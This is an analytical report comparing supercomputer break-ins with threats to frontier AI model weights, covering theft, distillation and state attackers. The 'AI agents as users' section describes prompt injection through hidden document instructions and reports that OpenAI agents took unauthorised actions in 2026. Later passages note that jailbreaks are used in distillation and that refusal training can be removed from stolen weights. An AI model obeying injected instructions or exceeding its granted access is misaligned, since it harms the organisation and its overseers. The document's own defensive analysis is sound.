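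OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes Venado as a shared resource for researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. There seems to be no public count of its users. OpenAI put the number of scientists across all the national laboratories at about 15,000, which is at best a loose upper limit.

So Venado has a shared user population like an HPC centre's, but Keating describes it as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, which users reach from their desktop computers much as other people use a chatbot. A stolen password would be of little use to an outsider, and anyone inside who copied the weights would still have to carry the file out. The supercomputer cases can inform the step between getting in and taking the file out, where somebody with an ordinary account tries to become root. Neither the laboratory nor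 OpenAI has said how it separates users from the files that contain the weights. The loss would also be smaller than it once was, since o3 is now well behind OpenAI's best models.

Restricting users by moving to the classified network cut off a number of research projects, which Keating gives as one big reason Los Alamos planned two more supercomputers. Similar restrictions would probably disrupt an AI company more. Thiergart, the co-leader of the industry group on protecting weights, argued that US security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. She also thought that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would slow research too much. If she is right, AI companies can limit the number of users but can't vet them the way a weapons laboratory does.

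### AI agents as users

Responders to the 2004 and 2020 break-ins could assume that a person controlled every account. On a frontier AI cluster, some users are AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using other software. An agent needs credentials to do this, either its own or those of the researcher who started it.

Agents could make *n* much larger, but they fit the assumption of independence even worse than people do, because a thousand agents may all be copies of one model. If an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model obeys them, the same trick may work on every copy that reads the document. Suppose the trick has a 0.1 per cent chance of working. The attacker would have a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one of a thousand independent accounts, but a 0.1 per cent chance of getting all of a thousand identical agents at once. If a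 copy of the model is available elsewhere, the attacker can also test variations of the trick on it and use only one that works.

An agent can also misuse its access without any outside attacker. According to OpenAI, some of its agents took unauthorised actions on its research computers in July 2026. A year earlier, Thiergart had argued that companies should treat their models as a new type of insider threat, one that might act on a scale existing insider security had never handled. A malicious employee, by contrast, works at human speed, and a security team can interview her afterwards.

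What an agent can do depends largely on whose credentials it has. If a researcher starts a hundred agents under her own name, the company's list of users still shows one person, and each agent can open whatever she can.

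## What have intruders taken from supercomputers and from AI companies?

Intruders have used supercomputers' processors and copied data stored on the machines. Their best-known thefts, though, are of passwords and keys. Nobody has publicly shown what those behind the most widespread intrusions of 2020 were after.

### What intruders took from supercomputers

The table sorts the cases by what intruders took, which is easier to establish than why they took it. One intrusion can appear in several rows.

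| What intruders took | Clearest case | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time | Mining software on some academic machines in 2020 | Whether mining was the purpose of the other 2020 intrusions |
| Further credentials | Passwords in 2003–2005; 430 private keys from Fugaku in 2026 | Whether anyone logged in elsewhere with Fugaku's keys |
| Source code | Cisco's, in May 2004 | Why the intruder wanted it |
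| Personal data | Details of 4,222 Fugaku users, which RIKEN treats as leaked | Whether anyone has misused them |
| Nothing identified | Bath in May 2020 | Whether the intruders took nothing or left no trace of it |

Of these cases, the Cisco theft comes closest to the theft of a company's secrets, and it seems to have been opportunistic. Security staff at the supercomputing laboratories were watching the intruder when he captured passwords that a legitimate user of Cisco's computers had typed on a compromised machine. *Internet Attack Called Broad and Long Lasting by Investigators* (Markoff and Bergman, 2005) reports that they warned Cisco but that he took the code almost immediately. One expert on the case guessed that he wanted to impress people in online chat rooms.

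His boasts are poor evidence of what he took. He claimed to have stolen blueprints of the F-18 fighter from a naval air station, but a Navy spokesman said any attempt there had been too minor to generate a report. He also claimed to have breached the White Sands Missile Range, which confirmed unauthorised access but said he had obtained only weather forecasts.

Press reports can also misclassify what was taken. TechRadar published Udinmwen's *Hackers infiltrate Japan's former world-leading Fugaku supercomputer* (2026) under a page title about stolen "credentials for over 4,500 users", but RIKEN's figure of about 4,600 was for people whose personal data may have leaked. The intruders stole 430 private keys. A thief can log in with a key but can at most use an e-mail address to help trick its owner.

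Academic work has the same problem with motives. Leal, Wright-Hamor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Risk in High Performance Computing Attacks*, rated six documented attacks by the intruders' capability, intent and choice of targets. They attributed the 2020 intrusion at ARCHER, the British national supercomputer, to espionage, but cited only ARCHER's service status page, an unusual source for an intruder's motive.

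### The dispute over 2020

The mining explanation came from the security response team of EGI, a federation of research computing centres across Europe. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes the team's advisory, which blamed one malicious group that wanted processors for mining. The currency was Monero, which people can mine on ordinary processors.

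The team had found mining software. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Attacks on high-performance computers by crypto miners?*, which relays a report by the German site heise online, describes some compromised machines mining cryptocurrency while others relayed the intruders' traffic. In one case the miners ran only at night to avoid detection, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*.

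The affected centres doubted the mining explanation. The University of Edinburgh, which hosted ARCHER, said reports of mining there were incorrect (The Block, *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners*, 2020). Dieter Kranzlmüller, who directs the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich, told heise in mid-May that the attackers looked like professionals who wanted more than mining. By June he was more cautious, calling mining "merely a hypothesis" in LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020). Davenport suspected that the mining was camouflage.

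Separating the intrusions resolves much of the disagreement. EGI's team described two incidents, and Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020) compared them. In the first, compromised machines contacted a pool server, which coordinates miners and collects their results. In the second, intruders left the .fonts and .low files that British centres warned one another about. The fingerprint of the .low file in Davenport's slides also appears in Cado's list for the second incident, so the British intrusions probably belong with that incident.

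M.Léveillé and Sanmillan, researchers at the security company ESET, reached a similar division after sharing information with CERN's security team and others. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021), in *A Wild Kobalos Appears*, count three campaigns against HPC centres between late 2019 and mid-2020:

- The earliest used Kobalos, a hidden program that let its operators run commands on a machine. Most of the infected machines that ESET investigated also had an altered SSH program that stole passwords, much like the one from 2003–2005. ESET found no clue to what the operators wanted.
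- The second seems to have focused on mining, with completely different tools.
- The third was the most widespread, and investigators found no payload, meaning no software that did whatever the intruders had come to do.

The second and third campaigns are EGI's two incidents. The evidence therefore supports the mining explanation well for one campaign but not at all for the largest. By 20 May, EGI (2020) claimed only that mining software had affected the targeted facilities "in some instances".

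One group could still have been behind both incidents. Cado found that intruders in both had logged in from the same compromised machine at a university in Kraków. The pool server had also shared a security certificate with a server in China that Cado linked to both incidents. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan thought the overlap in addresses was odd but couldn't tell whether the campaigns were connected. Two groups can break into the same badly protected machine, but the shared certificate is harder to explain as a coincidence.

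Mining software can work as camouflage only if investigators find it, and Edinburgh denied that there had been any mining at ARCHER. Camouflage could therefore explain the British intrusions only if the same group was also mining elsewhere and expected investigators to connect the two. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that journalists applied the findings from one incident to the other.

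A Silicon UK report is a clear example of this kind of mixing. It cited Cado for the claim that the attackers had used a Linux flaw, CVE-2019-15666, to install mining software. Cado's post mentions the flaw only in a quotation from an anonymous commenter on the website Slashdot, who wrote that the intruders were "possibly" using it and didn't mention mining.

The evidence for espionage is no stronger. Some reports suggested that the intruders wanted research on Covid-19. Kranzlmüller doubted this because LRZ had no major Covid projects at the start of the year, when the first hacks took place. He also said that outsiders would struggle to use such specialised data and that scientists publish the results anyway. He knew of no evidence for the suspicion that the attacks came from China.

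### How motive shapes conduct, and what would settle the question

Cryptocurrency mining earns a little from each processor for each hour of use, so intruders profit most by running miners on many processors for as long as possible. This produces heat, raises the electricity bill and slows everyone else's work. *Malware incident* (Pooyan, 2024), a log entry from a university physics laboratory, describes a miner that ran under the name of an ordinary Linux process and used all of one computer's processing power for about two days. The load was obvious, although Pooyan at first treated it as a memory problem.

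Careful miners are harder to notice. They usually limit how much of each processor they use, according to CERT-EU, the security response team for the European Union's institutions. This can still be worthwhile on a supercomputer. LRZ's SuperMUC had about 300,000 processor cores, so a miner that took 5 per cent of them would have 15,000, five times as many as Bath's Balena had in total. Whether anyone would notice depends on how much the machine's normal load varies.

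A thief has to succeed only once, and copying a file takes little processing power. The thief can then leave or wait quietly for something more valuable. Stolen credentials are especially easy to hide in normal traffic because they are small. A private SSH key is at most a few kilobytes, so all 430 from Fugaku would fit into a file smaller than a typical photograph.

Kranzlmüller argued that LRZ would have noticed a sudden rise in power consumption or a large data transfer that nobody had arranged. If he was right, large-scale mining and bulk theft are both unlikely at LRZ, but a thief who wanted only keys would have caused neither. The timing also counts somewhat against mining, because if intruders had access from the start of the year until mid-May, a miner would have given up months of income by waiting.

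A log-altering tool like the .low file doesn't show whether an intruder came to spy or to mine cryptocurrency. *Attacks Embedding XMRig on Compromised Servers* (2021), from Japan's computer emergency response team, JPCERT/CC, describes ordinary miners who altered the logs, deleted the tool they had used to do it, and then tried to break into other servers.

Four kinds of evidence would do more to settle the dispute:

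- Mining software, or a connection to the pool server, on a machine that also had the .fonts and .low files. This would tie the largest campaign to mining.
- A gap between the work that the scheduler had assigned and the work that the processors did. Mining outside the scheduler would cause such a gap, although an intruder could also submit a miner as an ordinary job.
- Network records, stored where the intruders couldn't edit them, of how much data went out and where.
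- Records of which files the intruders opened. A search through one field of research would suggest espionage, while a search through SSH settings would suggest that they were still spreading.

Much of this evidence probably no longer exists. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan report that most of the HPC victims were poorly prepared for forensic work, particularly tracing what had happened. Bavarian prosecutors opened an investigation in 2020 and may know more than the centres have published. The motive behind the largest campaign is still unknown. The intruders may not have reached their objective before the centres shut them out, which would also explain the missing payload.

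Before 2020, the people caught mining cryptocurrency on supercomputers were usually employees. ZDNet's *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* cites two such cases from 2018, in Russia and Australia.

### Break-ins at AI companies and their suppliers

If AI clusters attracted the same intruders as supercomputers, known break-ins should involve the same mix of cryptocurrency mining and stolen credentials. Break-ins at some companies that use AI do, but the few disclosed cases at frontier AI companies look different.

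In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told employees in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

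The objective stage resembles the Cisco theft, since the intruder took technical information and had no apparent interest in processors. The other stages are harder to compare because OpenAI hasn't explained how the intruder got in, and there is no public sign that the intruder moved from machine to machine, as happened in the supercomputing cases. A forum like this could still help a later attacker by showing who works on what.

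The closest match to the supercomputing record is a campaign called ShadowRay, which the security company Oligo described in March 2024. Ray is free software that divides a computing job among machines, and many companies use it for AI. Anyone who can reach Ray's control interface can submit a job without logging in. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, considered this a design choice because users are supposed to run Ray inside a protected network. Many users had left it open to the internet, and attackers had been taking over their clusters since September 2023.

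The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and collected credentials, including SSH keys, database passwords and access tokens for AI services. In November 2025 Oligo reported a second campaign, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to find and attack other exposed clusters. They also disguised their miners as ordinary system processes and limited the miners' load.

ShadowRay closely resembled the supercomputer intrusions at three stages. The attackers got in through something open to the internet, as at Fugaku. They gathered credentials that could take them further, as in all three supercomputing cases. They wanted processor time, at least in part, as in EGI's first incident. ShadowRay therefore confirms that AI hardware attracts cryptocurrency miners when its owner leaves it exposed. No frontier company is known to have been among the victims, so ShadowRay is weaker evidence about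 clusters behind a VPN.

Other intruders have come in through software that AI companies install. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular library that lets a program use models from many companies. The added code searched each machine for SSH keys, cloud credentials and Kubernetes secrets. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed that the attack had affected it.

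A week later, attackers did much the same to Axios, a library for sending web requests. OpenAI disclosed in April that an automated process for signing its Mac applications had downloaded the malicious version. The company replaced the signing certificate as a precaution and said it had found no evidence that the attackers had reached user data or altered its software.

These attacks spread in almost the same way as those of 2003–2005. The earlier intruder replaced an SSH program shared by everyone on one machine, while the 2026 attackers replaced a library shared by thousands of organisations. Each then waited for the altered software to capture credentials. The method of entry was new, because the attackers needed neither an account at the victim nor a page the victim had exposed. Installing updates quickly would have closed the local flaws of 2003–2005, but it made the 2026 attack more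 likely to succeed.

Intruders can also take an AI company's data from a supplier without touching the company's own machines. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder at Mixpanel, an analytics company, had taken the names and e-mail addresses of some of OpenAI's business customers. This loss belongs in the same row of the table as the personal data from Fugaku.

The intrusion at Sakura Internet, the Japanese hosting company, is more worrying for anyone who rents processors. According to *What Sakura Internet's Breach Disclosure Teaches Us* (Hamamoto, 2026), the intruder reached customers' rented servers through Sakura's own management environment. Customers could not have blocked that route by securing their own servers. Fugaku's intruder also started on the administrators' side. Sakura found unauthorised logins, or could not rule them out, on 951 accounts. It found no effect on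 its cloud service or on the GPU machines it rents out.

Sakura also discovered that an intruder had access to its sales system from April 2023 to March 2026, apparently in a separate intrusion. The system held records of up to 1,360,563 member accounts and some customers' initial passwords in readable form. The company has not confirmed that the intruder took any data. Keeping access for almost three years would be strange for a miner but would suit someone collecting information.

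### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of December 2026, no frontier AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that an intruder copied the weights of one of its models. In the OpenAI forum case, the intruder took employees' discussions. The reported misuse of a contractor's access to Mythos Preview let outsiders use the model but not copy it. Accusations of distillation don't imply that weights were copied, since distillation needs only a model's outputs.

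Intruders have stolen model weights from at least one smaller company. In October 2022 NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and pictures, announced that somebody had broken into its code repositories. The stolen files, including the weights of its image generator, soon circulated online. People were running the model within days, and NovelAI had no way to take the copies back. However, NovelAI had far weaker defences than a frontier developer, and its model was small enough to run on a home computer.

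The best-known leaks from larger companies had a different cause. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on the forum 4chan for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

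In both cases, someone who had received the weights legitimately seems to have leaked them. Such a person does not need to break in or spread through a network, so the supercomputing cases don't show how to stop them. Counting these leaks as intrusions would suggest that outsiders have already stolen weights from frontier companies, which the public evidence on these leaks does not show.

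## Why are model weights a different target from computing time or research data?

When an HPC centre discovers an intruder, it can stop most of the loss. Cutting off access ends the theft of computing time, and replacing the SSH keys makes the stolen ones useless. A company can't stop the loss this way once an intruder has copied its model weights, because the copy keeps working on the intruder's own machines. The table compares the assets on this and four other properties.

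| Property | Computing time | SSH keys | Unpublished research data | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How concentrated the value is | Spread over many processors and hours | Depends on what each key opens | Spread over many projects | One set of files holds the result of the whole training effort |
| Whether the owner can undo the theft | Can end it, but can't recover the hours used | Yes, once every machine that accepts the key removes it | No | No |
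| How soon the value decays | When access ends | When the owner replaces the key | Mostly on publication | Over months, as rivals catch up |
| What else the thief needs | Software such as a miner | A machine that accepts the key | Knowledge of the field | Processors, serving software and some engineers |
| Who suffers | The centre and its users | The account holder and other institutions | Researchers, sometimes companies | The company and possibly the public |

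Nobody can recall copied research data either. But scientists publish most academic work anyway, as LRZ director Kranzlmüller said of Covid-19 data, so a thief usually gains only a head start.

HPC centres also hold work that nobody plans to publish. Companies use Fugaku, and a manufacturer's simulations of an unreleased product could help a competitor for years. Personal data is another exception. Fugaku's users can replace their keys, but they can't easily change their home addresses, which an intruder may have. Weights therefore aren't the only data that an owner can't make secret again, but they are unusual in how much the owner can lose in a single theft.

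### What the weights are worth

RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights*, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. RAND (2024) singled out the weights because they combine all the processor time, training data and research that go into a model. Copying the weights gives a thief the model without any of these inputs, all of which a rival would need to build an equally good one.

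The most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, charted in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. That covers only the run that produces the finished model. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went into the final runs of released models. Much of the rest paid for experiments to find out what works. Someone who steals the weights benefits from those experiments even without obtaining the records of them.

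Stolen computing time is worth far less than stolen model weights. If an intruder took 5 per cent of a cluster the size of Meta's larger one, or 800 GPUs, for a year without anyone noticing, the time would be worth about $14 million. This assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour, which is within the range of rental prices that Denain and Wu use. At that rate, the intruder would need 21 years to match the cost of one $300 million training run.

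Stolen weights may be worth much less to the thief than the owner spent on training the model. Their value depends on how long the model stays ahead of others and what the thief can do with it.

### How long stolen weights stay valuable

Some developers release models with open weights, which anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026. For cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A thief who only wants a good general model could wait a few months and download one about as good as today's best closed model.

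Matching an old model also becomes cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, a model that cost $300 million to train would cost about $106 million to match after one year and less than $40 million after two. These figures apply only if whoever is catching up knows the newer techniques.

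The commercial value of stolen weights falls quickly, but the danger from misuse may last longer because the stolen model doesn't get worse. If it can help an amateur make a weapon, it can still do so two years later. Its usefulness for finding software flaws is more likely to fade, as defenders with newer models find and fix the same flaws.

### What the thief still needs

An intruder who mines cryptocurrency uses the victim's processors and electricity, but someone who steals model weights usually has to provide their own to run the model. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a frontier model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or under $7 for a million words. The main obstacle is getting enough suitable processors, because the whole model has to fit into their combined memory. A one-terabyte model needs at least 13 GPUs with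 80 gigabytes of memory each. A criminal group could plausibly obtain that many, but serving millions of customers would take far more.

The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, but RAND doesn't expect this to be much of a barrier. Many employees have to know the architecture, it is small enough for an engineer to remember, and the thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

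A thief who stole only the weights would still need serving software, which spreads the model over several processors and turns requests into answers. Free versions exist for models with published designs, but the thief might have to adapt one to a secret design. The thief would also lack the developer's other software, such as the tools that let a model search files or run programs. The copy would fall behind the developer's later versions unless the thief could improve it or steal again.

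The copy would also lack some of the developer's safeguards. A developer can check requests and answers with separate filters, watch for suspicious patterns of use, and close a customer's account. These safeguards operate outside the model, so they don't apply to a copy on someone else's machines. The developer also trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the copy keeps the effects of that training because they are in the weights. But a thief can weaken them by training the model further on examples in which it complies. RAND considers it "eminently feasible" to abuse a stolen model without restrictions or monitoring.

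The theft of model weights could harm people who have never dealt with the company they were stolen from. Mining cryptocurrency on a hacked supercomputer mainly hurts the centre and its users, but if somebody uses a stolen model to attack hospitals, most of the harm falls on the hospitals and their patients. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on protecting its weights.

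Anthropic delayed the start of training on a new frontier model by more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), which cites the company's stock-market prospectus. That is a long delay, given that open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier.

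### The case that weight theft is overrated

A rival four months behind has little reason to attempt a difficult break-in for something it will soon have anyway. It can read published research, hire people who know what works, and study how the leading models behave. Denain and Wu point out that even knowing something is possible helps a follower decide what to try. Each of these lets the follower skip some of the experiments that take up most of a leading company's research computing.

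If followers do skip experiments, they should use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. Denain and Wu's figures for two Chinese companies are inconclusive. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai is close to OpenAI, and all the estimates are uncertain.

The short gap is still a good reason to doubt that many companies would risk stealing weights for commercial gain. But it reflects all the methods rivals now use to keep up, including distillation. If American companies managed to stop distillation, the gap might widen, which would make theft more attractive. The gap is also weak evidence about models that aren't on sale.

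### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs. A developer sends many questions to the stronger model, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. The technique is not suspicious in itself. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that major AI companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics also distil companies' models for research.

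The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused groups based mostly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

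In September the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The agencies believe this was "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying the government ordered it.

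The companies allegedly hid their identities by sending requests through grey-market intermediaries known as transfer stations. They spread the work over several providers and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked them. They mostly wanted skills such as software engineering and step-by-step reasoning. MiniMax also tried to convince Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that it was a MiniMax product.

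The agencies conclude that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and saves them a great deal of time and money. They infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the number of requests reflects a company's effort and doesn't measure how much its model learned. Quartz noted that accusers had not previously released evidence of how much of China's recent progress came from distillation rather than independent work.

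Distilled answers are probably a small part of the text these models learn from. Ten billion tokens is about 45 gigabytes of English. RAND cites a rumour that GPT-4 was trained on 10 terabytes, and 45 gigabytes would be less than half a per cent of that. A small amount of well-chosen text can still improve a model a lot, but the company first has to train a capable model on other text.

Some dates in the advisory are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek also released later versions of V3, so the agencies may have combined several campaigns into one. If this is an error, it doesn't refute the general accusation, but it makes the account of DeepSeek less reliable.

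Distillation doesn't require a break-in. The company doing it opens accounts, possibly under false names, and asks the model questions as any customer would, so we can't use past supercomputer intrusions to estimate how often it will happen or to work out how to stop it.

### What distillation cannot copy

A company that distils a model can learn only from the answers it receives, so it may miss abilities that its questions didn't test. When the original model refuses to help with something dangerous, the new model can't learn how to do it from the refusal. Jailbreaking the original model can get around this, and Kratsios accused the China-based groups of doing so, but each attempt may draw attention.

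Distillation is impossible if the developer doesn't let outsiders use the model, and difficult if only a few customers known to the developer have access, as with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It also requires continued access. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive, which would make the collected data less useful.

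None of these limits applies to someone with the weights. The thief has the whole model, including abilities nobody has thought to test, and can query it indefinitely without the developer knowing. They don't need to train a model of their own first.

### Stealing the methods instead

An attacker could also steal what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight can be a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code or a trick that a researcher could explain in a few sentences.

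With the help of 20 experts, researchers identified 44 attack vectors, or methods an attacker could use to get at insights. Most come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of people in conversation and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Neither of these two methods would work for stealing a frontier model's weights, because the file is far too large to memorize.

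The supercomputer cases cover only a few of the 44 attack vectors, such as stolen credentials and incorrect settings. The list also includes bribery, seduction and eavesdropping, and the experts were most worried about attackers who work through people. But the number of vectors is a poor measure of risk, because each is a single technique and a real operation would combine several.

Stolen weights give a thief one model to use immediately, but a stolen insight could improve every model the thief builds later. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published would have had no new model to run, but could have made their later models much more useful.

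The intruder who copied discussions from OpenAI's internal forum in 2023 may have taken something valuable without reaching a model. The value depends on who received the information, since an insight is of little direct use without the processors, data and engineers to apply it. Some insights also lose their value within weeks because other researchers discover the same thing. Weights are useful to a wider range of thieves and can also reveal some of the techniques behind the model.

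### Why a state might still want the weights

A state can more easily provide the processors and engineers that an ordinary thief lacks, and it doesn't need to sell the model or admit to having it. It can also use several methods at once to obtain a model's capabilities. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood listed both distillation and traditional economic espionage among the threats from China.

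Secrecy is one reason to steal a model's weights rather than use the model through an account. An intelligence agency that uses an American model through an account reveals its questions to the developer, even if it hides its name. With its own copy, it can ask about a target's network or a weapon design without outsiders seeing the request.

A copy of the weights would also help a state attack anyone who relies on the same model, because the state could test hidden instructions on the copy first. This would be especially useful against a closed system like the one at Los Alamos, where outsiders can't experiment with the laboratory's copy of o3.

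An article on distillation in Just Security focuses mainly on military use, arguing that the US government has a national security interest in keeping extracted capabilities away from China's armed forces. The concern is greater for weights because a thief would get all of the model's abilities.

A lead of a few months may also be worth more to a state than to a company. If a stolen model helps a spy agency break into a foreign ministry's network, the agency can keep its access long after open-weight models have caught up. A state whose own companies are only four months behind has little reason to risk a major operation to steal a model for everyday work. The incentive is strongest when a developer has withheld a model from the public because of what it can do, since no one can download or buy an equivalent and distillation is hard or impossible.

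## Do state attackers appear in the supercomputing record, and are AI companies ready for them?

States break into research institutions, and courts or governments have named the culprits in several cases, but not in the supercomputer intrusions of 2020 or 2026. The intruder of 2003–2005 was a teenager. There is good public evidence that states want research data and researchers' passwords, but there seems to be no confirmed case of a state taking over a shared supercomputer.

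### Break-ins that courts and governments have attributed

The earliest well-documented case began in August 1986 at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, where Clifford Stoll was looking into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computing time. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how an intruder had gained root access through a flaw in a text editor. Stoll and his colleagues let the intruder stay and printed out what he typed. The intruder used the laboratory's computers to attack about 450 others, many of them military, and got into more than 30. He searched for words such as "nuclear" and "SDI", the American missile defence programme, so his interests were much clearer than those of the 2020 intruders.

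The intrusions were traced to Hanover, and in 1990 a West German court convicted Markus Hess and two other men of spying for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. They were private hackers who sold what they found. A state can therefore obtain stolen research without doing the hacking itself, and an intruder's methods may reveal little about who ends up with the stolen material.

In 2018 the US Justice Department charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of academic data and other material, partly for Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The charges haven't come to trial. According to the indictment, the group sent deceptive e-mails to more than 100,000 professors around the world and got into about 8,000 of their accounts. That is 8 per cent over about four years, or roughly 2 per cent a year, which happens to match the higher of the invented values in the earlier calculation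 of the chance of account compromise. Employees with hardware security keys should be harder to fool than professors with only a password.

The US government has also blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. Politico reported that the attack affected the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories, among others. The Department of Energy said at the time that it had found the code only on business networks. In 2022 a group that Britain and the United States later tied to Russia's security service, the FSB, made fake login pages for three other American laboratories, Brookhaven, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore. Reuters, which revealed the attempt, couldn't determine whether it had worked.

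In 2022 a Chinese government agency in turn accused the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University, a school in Xi'an that does military research, and taking more than 140 gigabytes of data. Governments can use intercepted messages and informants to identify an attacker, but they seldom publish that evidence, and they have political reasons to name some culprits and not others.

### Company findings and guesses

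Security companies can compare malicious programs and the servers that control them, but they usually can't prove who carried out an attack. In July 2025 Microsoft attributed attacks on its SharePoint software to three groups in China, two of which it considered state actors. The Department of Energy later confirmed that somebody had tried to get into SharePoint servers at Fermilab, its particle physics laboratory. That could have been one of the three groups or someone else, since other attackers soon began to exploit the same flaws.

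The Kobalos malware looks more like the work of a well-funded group than any other case in the supercomputing record, mainly because it hid so well. ESET, the company that found it, didn't attribute it to anyone. On many machines, the operators built Kobalos into the SSH server, the program that accepts remote logins. The altered server behaved normally unless a connection came from one particular source port (a number that identifies the caller's end of a connection). It then opened a hidden channel that only someone with the right password and private key could use. The operators could also turn any infected machine into a control server for the others, so they didn't depend on a central server that investigators could shut down.

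ESET researchers M.Léveillé and Sanmillan wrote that such sophistication is rare in Linux malware. They used the source port to search the internet for infected machines and warned the owners. The victims included European HPC centres, a large internet provider in Asia and a North American maker of security software. A spy agency could plausibly target these organisations, but so could criminals who sell access.

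Sophistication alone is poor evidence of a state attacker. ESET estimates that Ebury, another hidden program that steals SSH credentials, has infected about 400,000 servers since 2009. Its operators made money from spam and fraud, and a US court sentenced one of them, a Russian, Maxim Senakh, to prison in 2017.

Other links to states are guesses. In 2007 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which runs some of the fastest American supercomputers, disclosed that intruders had tricked staff with e-mails and might have copied a database of visitors. The New York Times obtained a government memorandum that linked some of the attack's internet addresses to China. An attacker can route traffic through another country, so the addresses didn't show who was responsible. The suspicion about China in 2020 rested on even less evidence, as LRZ's director said.

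As of 5 December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed the Fugaku intrusion. Fugaku's national importance would make it an attractive target for a state, but also for someone who wanted to boast.

### RAND's two scales

State attackers range from a small team working through a long list of targets to an operation with the full support of an intelligence service. RAND's report on securing model weights sorts operations into five levels of Operational Capacity (OC), so the same agency can run an OC5 operation against one target and an OC2 operation against another. The figures are rough upper limits.

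| Level | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One | Several days | $1,000 | No attack infrastructure |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access |
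| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations | A year | $10 million | State infrastructure, legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The same, plus access built up over decades |

The matching Security Levels (SL) describe the defence:

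- SL1: the system can probably stop amateurs (OC1).
- SL2: it can probably stop professional but opportunistic attackers (OC2).
- SL3: it can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders (OC3).
- SL4: it can probably stop the standard operations of leading state agencies (OC4).
- SL5: it can probably stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

"Probably" is part of the definition. Even SL5 isn't a guarantee.

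### Where the supercomputer intruders fit

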